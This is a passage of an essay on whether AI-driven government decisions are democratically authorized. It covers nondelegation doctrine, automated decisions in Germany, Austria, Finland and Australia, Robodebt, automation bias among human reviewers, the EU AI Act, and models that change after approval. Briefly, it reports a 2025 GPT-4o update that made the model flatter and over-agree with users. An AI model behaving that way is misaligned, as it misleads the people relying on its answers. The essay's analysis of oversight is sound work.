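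| Did the legislature settle the essentials? | It set the income limit, but not how many honest tenants may lose payments | Parliament sets an acceptable ratio of harms and decides what happens to tenants during a check |
| Is the guidance definite enough to check against? | Only weakly, since "reasonable grounds" doesn't lead to a score of 80 | The ministry publishes what it counts as reasonable grounds, and a court can compare this with the Act |
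| Who controls the delegate? | The company chose the training cases and perhaps the cut-off | The ministry approves both and can change them without the company's consent |
| May the holder of the power pass it on at all? | The Act gives the power to the ministry and mentions neither software nor suppliers | Parliament expressly permits automated suspensions, or reserves them for officials |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Parliament might set the ratio of harms after a long debate, and the supplier might then change the system without telling anyone. Or the ministry might control every detail of a system that parliament never allowed it to use.

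The answers can also make one another worse. In *Consumers' Research*, the lower court thought that a vague grant to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company could together be unconstitutional, even if each was acceptable alone. The Supreme Court rejected this because the two doctrines address different problems, agencies legislating and private bodies governing. That may be right as law, but the Court trusted the private company partly because detailed FCC rules left it only estimates to make. If those rules had been vague, the same company doing the same job would have been making policy. Similarly, if parliament tells the ministry to act on "reasonable grounds" and the ministry passes those words on to its supplier, the supplier's engineers have to decide what the words mean.

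### A program's objective as an intelligible principle

The most optimistic legal argument for AI in government starts from the fact that the American nondelegation test is lenient. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) consider systems that make official decisions or choose rules. They give the example of Los Angeles, where software controls the traffic lights and no official can fully explain why a particular light turns red when it does. For more complicated rules, they imagine a workplace-safety agency that writes several possible regulations, simulates how employers would respond to each, and lets a program pick the one that scores best.

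Such a program needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximize or minimize. Coglianese and Lehr argue that courts that accept an instruction to act "in the public interest" must also accept a goal defined precisely enough to measure. In a summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2017), they claim that clear goals will "certainly satisfy" the intelligible principle test.

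Coglianese and Lehr also expect courts to be more lenient about delegation to algorithms than to private parties, because an algorithm has no interests of its own and optimizes whatever objective officials give it. Officials can also reject its choices, change its instructions or switch it off. Courts already let agencies rely on measuring tools. The FCC, for instance, used audience figures from a private company, Arbitron, when it applied limits on how many radio stations one owner could have. Coglianese and Lehr compare a learning algorithm to a thermometer that helps officials decide how cold to keep fish.

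The main objection is that code can state an objective precisely even if the legislature never chose that objective. Suppose engineers program the fraud system to minimize the money lost to undetected fraud plus a fixed amount for every honest tenant it flags, and parliament has not chosen the amount. With the figures from the fraud example, the program selects setting A if the amount is 200 euros. If it is 250 euros, the program selects setting B, which flags 7,840 fewer honest people.

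*Whitman* supports this objection. A lower court had suggested that the agency could cure an overly vague statute by adopting a stricter standard for itself. The Supreme Court disagreed, because choosing which part of an unlimited power to use is itself an exercise of that power. The statute itself must therefore contain an intelligible principle, and an objective function written by the agency doesn't affect whether it does.

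Coglianese and Lehr partly avoid the problem by starting with a case in which Congress expressly authorizes the algorithm. They presume that Congress would then also give it clear goals, but admit that in practice an agency is more likely to adopt a system under an ordinary statute. The legislature could remove the doubt by enacting the mathematics itself. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq imagine a law that defines a bank's duty to prevent money laundering as a specific formula for updating probabilities. The legislature would then have made the choice itself, as long as its members understood what the formula would do to people.

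The comparison with thermometers works for some systems. A program that adds up a tenant's payslips measures income, and anyone can check the answer. A score of 80 doesn't measure "reasonable grounds" in this way, because somebody has to decide how much risk of error is reasonable. In the Arbitron case, the court stressed that the FCC alone decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest. An algorithm may have no self-interest, but its supplier does and may prefer settings that make the product look successful.

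The argument also applies less well to newer systems. In 2017, most government systems learned to predict one outcome that officials had chosen. A ministry that uses a language model instructs it in ordinary words, and an instruction to "suspend payments on reasonable grounds" is as vague as the Act.

A written objective still has one advantage. American courts ask whether a statute lets judges and the public find out if an agency obeyed it. Caseworkers rarely write down how many wrongful suspensions they would accept to stop one fraud, but if the ministry has to publish a figure, parliament can object to it.

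### Procedures for a delegate that knows more

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses administrative law to consider what companies and regulators that oversee AI should let AI systems decide. He notes that legislatures and courts have long had to oversee agencies that know more than they do and may pursue their own aims, which is the same problem people will have with very capable AI systems.

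He argues by analogy with the intelligible principle and the major questions doctrine that people should delegate specific, limited tasks and perhaps not delegate some matters at all. An AI system might propose how capable a model must be before its developer has to run a full safety evaluation, and a responsible person would accept or reject the proposal. People might need to set critical risk thresholds and decide on the military use of autonomous AI themselves, or closely direct how AI systems do so.

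Caputo's most useful lesson is that a judge who can't tell whether an agency chose the right limit for a chemical can still ask whether the agency considered the evidence, answered the public's comments and gave its real reasons. He would impose similar duties on AI systems. He also warns against too much interference, because a legislature that second-guesses every technical decision loses the benefit of delegating.

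The duty to give real reasons is the hardest to transfer, because a language model can write a plausible justification for either answer. With an agency, memos and witnesses can contradict the official account. Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, hopes that research into models' internal workings, together with monitoring of their step-by-step reasoning, could eventually give a better guarantee that the stated reasons are real than courts get from human agencies. Some of his examples concern companies that would be delegating their own decisions, such as how to divide computing power among users. Good procedures might improve those decisions, but they wouldn't give the companies any authority from voters.

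### Where the analogy fails

Nondelegation doctrines divide power among bodies that are already accountable to someone. When Congress gives a choice to an agency, voters can still hold the president responsible for it, at least in theory. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, treats delegations to executive officials as delegations to the president, because the president directs them. One could likewise treat power given to an AI system as power given to whoever directs it, but that person may be hard to identify and may work for the system's supplier.

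Justice Scalia suggested that politics would limit delegation without much help from judges, since Congress can give power only to its rivals, the president or the courts. Rao doubts that this works even between Congress and the president, because members of Congress may prefer to avoid responsibility for hard choices. It seems even less likely to work for software, because a parliament may not notice when a procurement contract gives a supplier a power that parliament would fight to keep from a minister.

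An AI system also holds no office. *Meroni* and the German chain of legitimation assume a delegate that can be appointed and dismissed and can owe duties, such as giving reasons. A court that regards the system as a tool may conclude that the minister hasn't delegated anything, even if she knows little about what it does. On that reasoning, she could lose practical control of thousands of decisions without breaking a nondelegation rule. Rules on automating individual decisions may restrict her, but they have a different legal basis.

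American courts also rarely enforce the doctrine. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute under the intelligible principle test in some 90 years, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Rao thinks one reason is that it is hard to say when an official has stopped carrying out a law and started making one. This could change. Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC’s UDAP Rulemaking Authority* reports that in another 2026 case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts called the FTC's task of defining unfair business practices "startlingly abstract." Justice Gorsuch went further, although the remarks weren't necessary to the decision. For now, Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that an American court would accept most uses of AI under this doctrine. But the court's acceptance would be weak evidence of democratic authorization,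 because it would accept almost any other delegation too.

### Is the chain a fiction?

Some critics reject the picture of government behind these doctrines. In *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975), the legal scholar Richard Stewart described the traditional view of an agency as a "transmission belt" that carries the legislature's instructions to individual cases. He argued that vague statutes give agencies no such instructions. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson adds that officials must often work out a policy's aims as well as its means, because legislators leave the aims unclear or in conflict. Even the Supreme Court accepted in *Whitman* that most executive action involves some lawmaking.

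The critics are right about how officials work, but the chain of delegation doesn't depend on the transmission belt, because Parliament can authorize decisions without intending each one. It can grant a power within limits, watch how officials use it, and take it back, much as Eskridge's version of the doctrine allows.

Supporters of automation could use the criticism to support their case. If caseworkers never simply transmitted the people's will, replacing them with software does not deprive voters of officials who did. Voters may even gain, since Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* suggests that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions." This is plausible where the instruction is definite. For example, a program that compares incomes with a legal limit will probably apply the limit more consistently than a thousand caseworkers.

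It is much less plausible where parliament was vague on purpose. Suppose half of the governing majority wanted the ministry to suspend payments only on proof of fraud, and the other half wanted it to act on any suspicion. They agreed on "reasonable grounds" because both halves could accept the wording. Caseworkers can apply that compromise unevenly for years. A scoring system needs a cut-off, so whoever sets it at 80 gives one side most of what that side failed to win in parliament.

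The criticism also raises a problem for automation. If officials' decisions didn't get their legitimacy from carrying out instructions, they must have got it largely from elsewhere, such as from hearing the people affected, giving reasons and answering to courts. Stewart described how American judges had opened agencies' decisions to a wider range of affected groups. A ministry that automates its suspensions may leave the Act unchanged but abolish the interview in which a tenant could explain an odd bank transfer. On the transmission-belt view, this doesn't affect the decision's authority, but if the critics are right, it removes much of what justified the decision, and a more precise statute wouldn't replace it. How much this matters depends on the question, since a tenant may badly need a hearing on whether the 1,900 euros she received was income, but not on whether 1,900 is more than 1,800.

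## Automated administrative decisions and human sign-off

A tenant who wants a hearing or an appeal needs a decision to dispute and somebody who made it. She has both if an official studied her file and signed the letter, but if software suspends her payment and sends the letter, it is less clear who decided, or whether anybody did. Germany and Finland try to settle this in advance by limiting which decisions an authority may automate. In Australia, a court had to settle it afterwards, in a dispute about a letter assembled by a computer.

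### Germany and Austria

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from 2017, allows decisions to be made without human involvement under two conditions. According to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the case must leave the authority neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (a judgement that courts review only in part). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that one purpose of the section is to let only the legislature decide which procedures are suitable for automation. They found only a few uses in practice, such as broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

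The two conditions fit the idea of a chain of delegation well. If the law leaves only one correct answer, parliament has in effect already decided the case, and the software works out what it decided. Under the Housing Support Act from the earlier example, the ministry "may" suspend a payment. This gives it discretion, so section 35a would not allow the system to suspend payments alone. A German ministry might still be able to automate the suspension, because tax and welfare have their own procedural codes, which allow full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

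Some German lawyers doubted whether a fully automated decision could be an administrative act, because administrative acts normally express someone's intention. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that German law already treats some permits as granted when the authority lets a deadline pass, even though no official intended to grant them. On this view, the decision belongs to the authority because a statute says so, regardless of what any official intended.

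The safeguards are uneven. An authority that automates must still consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automatic process would miss, and a taxpayer can use a special section of the tax return to ask for a human. But if an authority automates without the necessary legal basis, scholars think the decision is usually unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form.

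Germany is also loosening the rule. Bavaria's parliament has passed a law that lets AI take discretionary decisions too, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. The state government mentioned subsidies, market licences and simple building permits as sensible first uses, while a Green member called the law a blank cheque. At the federal level, Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* describes an interior ministry draft, scheduled for a cabinet vote on December 2, that would let each authority decide for itself whether to automate. The draft would exclude complex balancing decisions and cases that seriously affect fundamental rights. Giving authorities this choice seems more important than the exclusions, because parliament would approve automation once, in general terms, and would no longer have to consider whether it suits a particular kind of decision.

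Until now, a person had to approve every formal administrative decision in Austria (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). On September 23, 2026, the lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions using fixed rules or AI, with no human involvement. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that the law covers discretionary cases, that the automated decisions will no longer name a responsible person, and that an objection within two weeks, with or without reasons, cancels the decision retroactively. The upper house still has to approve the law, but observers expect it to do so.

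That objection is a strong remedy for people who use it, because they don't have to prove the machine was wrong, but it does little for a tenant who is in hospital for those two weeks. An opposition member also complained that the law doesn't settle who is responsible for errors, and removing the name makes it harder to find out who is.

### Finland

Finland's rules on automated administrative decisions took effect on May 1, 2023. According to Varma's *Automated decision-making*, they allow automation only where a decision needs no individual consideration. Slides by the legal researcher Hirvonen (2023) describe the bill as covering only rule-based systems. The transport agency Traficom accordingly uses no learning AI for automated decisions and passes a case to an official if anything in it needs separate investigation. Finnish Customs sends some suitable cases to staff for random checks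 and never automates sanctions.

The Finnish constitution makes public officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. When no officer has seen a decision, it is hard to say whose act it was. Finland therefore attaches responsibility to the procedure. Before an authority starts automating, it must make a formal deployment decision that sets out the procedure and its conditions. The patent and registration office, PRH, publishes its own. An investigator can still ask who approved the rule applied to a claim, even if no official decided that claim.

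In the stopped-payment example, officials could make such a decision for the rule "stop the payment if income exceeds the limit," but not for a trained model's score of 80, because "reasonable grounds" calls for individual consideration. The rules leave a gap because they apply only when no officer approves the result. At the PRH, a system may also prepare a draft for an officer to handle, which Finnish law doesn't count as automated decision-making. The special safeguards then don't apply, even if the officer approves every draft unread.

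### Pintarich and the unread letter

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and in December 2014 the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by the end of January. The officer never read it. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later demanded most of the interest.

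In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. The majority agreed that the natural reading of the tax office's letter was that paying the sum it named would clear his debt. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest required someone to reach that conclusion in their mind and then express it. The tax officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel it. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

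Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past." He asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the result would look like a decision to people outside it. If the officer had dictated a letter, then signed and sent it without noticing a typist's error, nobody would let the agency disown the letter. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

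The case was about a template, so it has little direct bearing on AI, and the majority did not claim that their description of a decision fits every situation. Some Australian statutes also provide that a computer's decision counts as the agency's. Where no statute does, the majority's test has odd consequences. A tenant whose payment the software stopped could argue that nobody had decided to stop it, so the ministry still owes her the money. A tenant whom the software had told she could keep an overpayment would be in Pintarich's position. The ministry could choose whether to treat the letter as its decision depending on whether it liked the result.

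Kerr's view is better for the chain of accountability, because an authority has to answer for letters it sends in its own name. That doesn't mean every such letter is legally authorized.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It involved no trained model, and its main calculation was simple division.

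Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office usually had only her total earnings for a longer period, often a year. The scheme compared tax and benefit records. If they didn't match and she didn't supply payslips or other evidence, it divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefit. For the other half, she has no job and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

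| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Earnings according to averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | No claim | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The scheme would bill her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for people with irregular work, who are the people likely to need benefits for part of a year.

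The scheme lacked statutory authority because social security law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and an annual average doesn't show what that was. The government had to establish that a debt existed before it could demand repayment, but in practice recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from employers that had closed years before. In November 2019, the government conceded a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no proper basis.

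A law allowed the department's head to use computer programs to make decisions, and treated those decisions as the head's own. Elected ministers had approved the scheme, and properly appointed officials ran it. In the German terms used earlier, the scheme had the line of persons but lacked the line of content, because parliament had never authorized a debt calculated in this way.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging didn't fit the legislation. In early 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that said the law would need changing, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no new law was necessary. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. He rejected that finding. The commission also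 found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department running the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent.

From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge these rulings in court but kept using the method on everyone else. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other recipients couldn't easily learn of them.

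When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that from roughly 381,000 of them. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," and heard from families who linked it to suicides. A separate public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

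Robodebt only partly supports the claim that a human should approve every decision, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Staff had used income averaging before 2015, on a smaller scale and usually with more investigation, and it was no more lawful when a person did it. Caseworkers would have prevented many false debts if they had asked employers for payslips, but they would have approved those debts if they had only checked the computer's arithmetic.

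### How often reviewers catch a wrong answer

Experiments give some idea of how well people check a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The sample is small, but the doctors had more training than most benefit caseworkers are likely to get.

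Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

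The way an organization sets up the review also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the conditions under which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Many offices require caseworkers to explain in writing why they overrode the system, but not why they agreed with it, which seems likely to have the same effect. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

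Reviewers may also miss a pattern that is invisible in any single file. A caseworker who sees one migrant's suspended payment can't tell from it that the system suspends migrants' payments twice as often as other people's. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending choices with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

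None of these experiments involved officials deciding real benefit claims, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The results may still help in interpreting an official's signature. If a system wrongly recommends suspending benefits for 2,000 tenants and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, 1,200 tenants lose money under letters signed by an official. The review is worthwhile because it helps 800 people, but nobody has made a considered decision about the other 1,200.

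### Scores that settle the matter

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, for instance where a law authorizes the decision and provides safeguards. An organization could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it in refusing a loan. The case concerned Schufa, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked Schufa how it had scored her. Schufa gave only general information and argued that the bank made the decision, but the bank could hardly explain a score whose calculation it didn't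 know. The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else.

Under this rule, a welfare ministry caseworker's signature may have little legal effect if she nearly always follows the score. The supplier's score could then count as the decision, and the ministry would need a law that permits it. Parliament would have to approve the arrangement openly, so the rule is closely related to the question of authorization.

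Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that the court replaced a clear test (whether a human took part) with an uncertain one (how much the score influenced that person). A claimant may struggle to prove this influence, because caseworkers who follow 99% of the scores may have read every file and found the scores correct. The ministry could check by adding files with scores it knows are wrong. If caseworkers follow most of those too, the scores are determining the decisions.

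### The AI Act's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act tries to regulate the quality of human review. It generally treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. The public body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

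These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Benefit systems have the earlier date. The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not cover something like Robodebt's averaging.

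Another weakness is that the Act requires conditions under which oversight could work but sets no minimum number of errors that overseers must catch. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. He fears that requiring human oversight makes it easier to adopt bad systems, because having a person at the end of the process makes them seem safe. He proposes that agencies show that the oversight works before they rely on it. That seems right for a ministry, which could test its overseers with planted errors before using the system on real claims.

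### What a signature has to involve

A caseworker who reviews 200 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. That is enough time to check that a name matches, but not to find out whether an unusual bank transfer was a loan from a relative. Giving caseworkers more time may cost less than ministries assume. Reviewing 40,000 suspensions at 20 minutes each would take about 13,300 hours, which is roughly a year's work for eight full-time staff.

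She also needs information other than the score, such as the payslips, the tenant's own explanation and the main reasons for the system's suspicion. The order in which she sees it matters. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system misled them more when they saw it before forming their own view. The ministry could ask the caseworker to record a provisional answer before she sees the score, at least in a sample of cases.

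An official who signs off on automated decisions must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If she needs a manager's permission to overrule the system, or if her appraisal counts overrides as mistakes, she will soon stop overruling it. Overruling the system should take about as much effort as agreeing with it. She must also be free to say that the rule it applies is unlawful. A Robodebt reviewer, for example, would have needed the power to question income averaging, the unlawful method used to calculate debts, as well as the power to correct individual sums.

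Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. The caseworker should answer for her decision on a file if she had the means to judge it. Otherwise, holding her responsible only protects the people who set her workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed this way a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The manager who allotted two minutes per file should answer for errors nobody could catch in that time, and the minister should answer for a system that depends on such reviews.

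### Officials also follow templates

Human decisions rarely met this standard either. Caseworkers copy standard paragraphs, accept the default in a drop-down menu and follow a colleague's recommendation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. If an official's decision is still legitimate when they defer to an expert, it seems arbitrary to call it illegitimate when they defer to software.

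The reply succeeds when the template only states what the law requires. A caseworker who stops a payment because income exceeds a fixed limit adds nothing by thinking hard about it, and little would be lost by no longer requiring her signature. Officials can examine the rule once, publish it and take responsibility for it, as in Finland.

The comparison between automated scores and templates is weaker where the law requires judgement. Officials who write a template for suspensions on "reasonable grounds" can leave a space for unusual cases, and a caseworker who meets one can ask them what they meant. A supplier's score may contain choices about acceptable harm that no official ever made, so a caseworker who defers to it isn't deferring to anyone voters have authorized. A bad template is also usually applied by many people, any of whom may notice that something is wrong.

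However, the people who sign off do have to check the output. In Pintarich's case, a human with full authority to decide was involved from start to finish, and he could have caught the error by reading a letter of a few short paragraphs.

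## Authorizing systems that change after approval

The tax officer in Pintarich's case could have read the letter before it went out, and a Finnish authority can read the rule it approves in a deployment decision. Each check happens once, and software often changes afterwards. If the welfare ministry approves its fraud system in March and the supplier replaces the model inside it in June, it is unclear whether anybody has approved the system that suspends a payment in July.

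### What an approval can cover

The narrowest approval covers one fixed version of a system, such as the model as it stood on March 1, with its instructions and its cut-off of 80, so any change needs a new approval.

A broader approval covers any version that passes stated tests. The ministry might require every version to catch at least 75% of the fraud in a set of old claims and to flag at most 4% of the honest ones, as setting C did in the earlier example. Two versions can both pass and still treat people differently. With 98,000 honest claims, each version could flag 3,920 of them, with no claim flagged by both.

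The broadest approval covers a process for changing the system and specifies who may alter it, with which data and after which checks. Parliament already does roughly this with the civil service, since it regulates how ministries hire and train caseworkers but doesn't vote on individual caseworkers.

A contract for "the supplier's fraud detection service" could mean any of these, and nobody may notice the ambiguity until something changes.

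### Four ways a system changes

The most obvious change is a supplier update. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to screen job applicants. The vendor later replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. A ministry using such a system might see no difference on its screens.

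Staff can also **edit the instructions**. In another version of the example, the retailer's own human resources department uses a settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and the training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. A ministry would make a similar change if it lowered its cut-off from 80 to 75 or added one sentence to a language model's instructions.

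Some systems **learn in use**, by adjusting themselves to the results of past decisions. With benefits, this can make errors much worse. In the earlier example of 2,000 wrongly suspended tenants, only 200 complained. If the system treats every unchallenged suspension as correct, it will learn from 1,800 false examples of fraud and become more likely to flag people who resemble the tenants who didn't complain.

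Finally, **new kinds of cases** can change what a system does even if nobody alters it. If parliament opens housing support to students, a model trained only on employees' claims may treat a student's irregular income as a sign of fraud. An update to other software can have the same effect. In a hospital example from CERRE, one system estimates how risky an operation is, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about the patient afterwards. The first system's supplier recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may then perform worse because the scores it receives now mean something different.

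### Changes in deployed models

Researchers have measured such changes in commercial language models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, although both versions were called GPT-4.

Suppliers can miss changes in their own products. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said its tests before release had looked good, but none of those it used to decide on the release had measured flattery. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the software running its Claude models had made some answers worse for several weeks. At the worst hour, one fault sent 16%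 of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting. The models hadn't changed, so a customer who insisted on a fixed version would still have received worse answers.

None of these cases involved a benefits system, so they don't show how often a routine update would change who gets paid. Still, they give a ministry a reason to run its own checks rather than wait for the supplier to report a change.

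### Whether approval lapses

Some people may argue that approval lapses when a system changes, because people can authorize only what they could foresee, and a changed system may decide cases in ways that nobody foresaw. Its decisions would then fall outside the approval until somebody renewed it.

An approval can cover decisions that the approver did not foresee. Parliament authorizes decisions by caseworkers and ministers even though it can't foresee how a thousand caseworkers will interpret "reasonable grounds" or who will be minister in three years. Nobody can fully foresee what a large neural network will do with an unusual claim either, even if the network never changes. An approval probably covers whatever stays within the limits on which it depended. If a ministry approved a system because it flagged only 4% of honest tenants, that approval does not cover a version that flags 10%.

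An update to the ministry's AI system is like a circular that tells every caseworker to apply a new standard, and somebody with the authority to issue a circular has to sign it. The update changes how the ministry handles all 300,000 claims on the same night. Some compare it instead to an official learning on the job, since a caseworker may decide differently after six years and nobody thinks the ministry has to appoint her again. But caseworkers learn different things at different times, and a tribunal can ask one of them why she changed her mind.

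Courts can reinterpret a statute after parliament passes it. If judges decide that "reasonable grounds" in the statute requires written evidence, the statute keeps its authority even though it now works differently. But judges hear both sides and publish their reasons, and parliament can amend the statute if it dislikes the result. The comparison therefore supports AI system updates that a ministry announces and explains, but not unannounced ones.

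A third reply, that freezing a system preserves its errors, is harder to answer. If a model mistakes loans between relatives for wages, a frozen version will keep doing so for as long as the ministry uses it. It will also become less accurate as rents rise and people take new kinds of work. This is a good reason to approve some changes in advance, but it doesn't justify letting the supplier, which already influences much of what the system does, choose them alone.

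### How small changes add up

Suppose the supplier updates the system every month, and the ministry reruns the same 300,000 claims after each update. Each update changes the outcomes of 3,000 claims, or 1%. The ministry has promised a full review if an update changes more than 2% of outcomes, so none of these updates triggers one.

If each update changes the outcomes of a random 1% of claims, independently of earlier updates, the chance that a claim keeps the same outcome through all 24 updates is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. After two years, about 21% of claims, or about 64,000, have had their outcome changed at least once. Some will have changed back. If the only possible outcomes are pay and suspend, the share of claims whose outcome differs from the one the original version would give is (1 − 0.98²⁴) / 2, or about 19%.

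Real updates would probably be less random, because claims near the cut-off change more easily than others. Suppose only 30,000 claims ever change, and each update affects a random 3,000 of them. After two years, about 9% of all outcomes have changed at least once, and about 5% differ from the original. The total number of suspensions may not show these changes, since an update that stops 1,500 payments and restores 1,500 others leaves the total unchanged.

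The ministry's mistake was to compare each version with the one before it. If it instead compared each version with the last one it reviewed, the 2% limit would trigger a review at the third update in both examples. With random changes, there would be eight reviews in two years. Each review would still cover a difference of only about 3%, so reviewers could eventually approve a system that parliament would never have accepted at the start. A second limit, measured from the version parliament accepted, would prevent this. If that limit were 10%, the system would return to parliament at the twelfth update with random changes.

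### France: no rules that rewrite themselves

In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, reviewed a law that let public authorities make individual decisions solely on the basis of an algorithm. The law's challengers argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise the rules it applied, so an authority using one would not know its own rules, could not publish them in advance, and would have given up its power to make them.

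The court upheld the law because it read the law as letting an algorithm apply only rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. The authority also had to keep control of the algorithm and its development, so that it could explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had handled her case. The court concluded that no authority may rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

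Under the decision, a French welfare ministry could presumably still retrain its system every month if an official checked and approved each new version before use, but it couldn't let the system change its own cut-off without that approval. Other conditions in the decision might be harder to meet. The ministry couldn't use the algorithm as the sole basis for decisions if the supplier's trade secrets prevented the ministry from disclosing how it worked, or if it processed health data, as it might for disabled tenants. If a tenant appealed, the ministry would have to reconsider her case without relying only on the algorithm.

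The duty to explain may be the strictest condition for a large neural network, even one that never changes. The duty to validate is vaguer, and an official who approves every monthly version without reading it would arguably satisfy its wording but not its purpose. Like the European data protection rule, all of these limits apply only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so a token signature could again get around them.

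### Changes approved in advance

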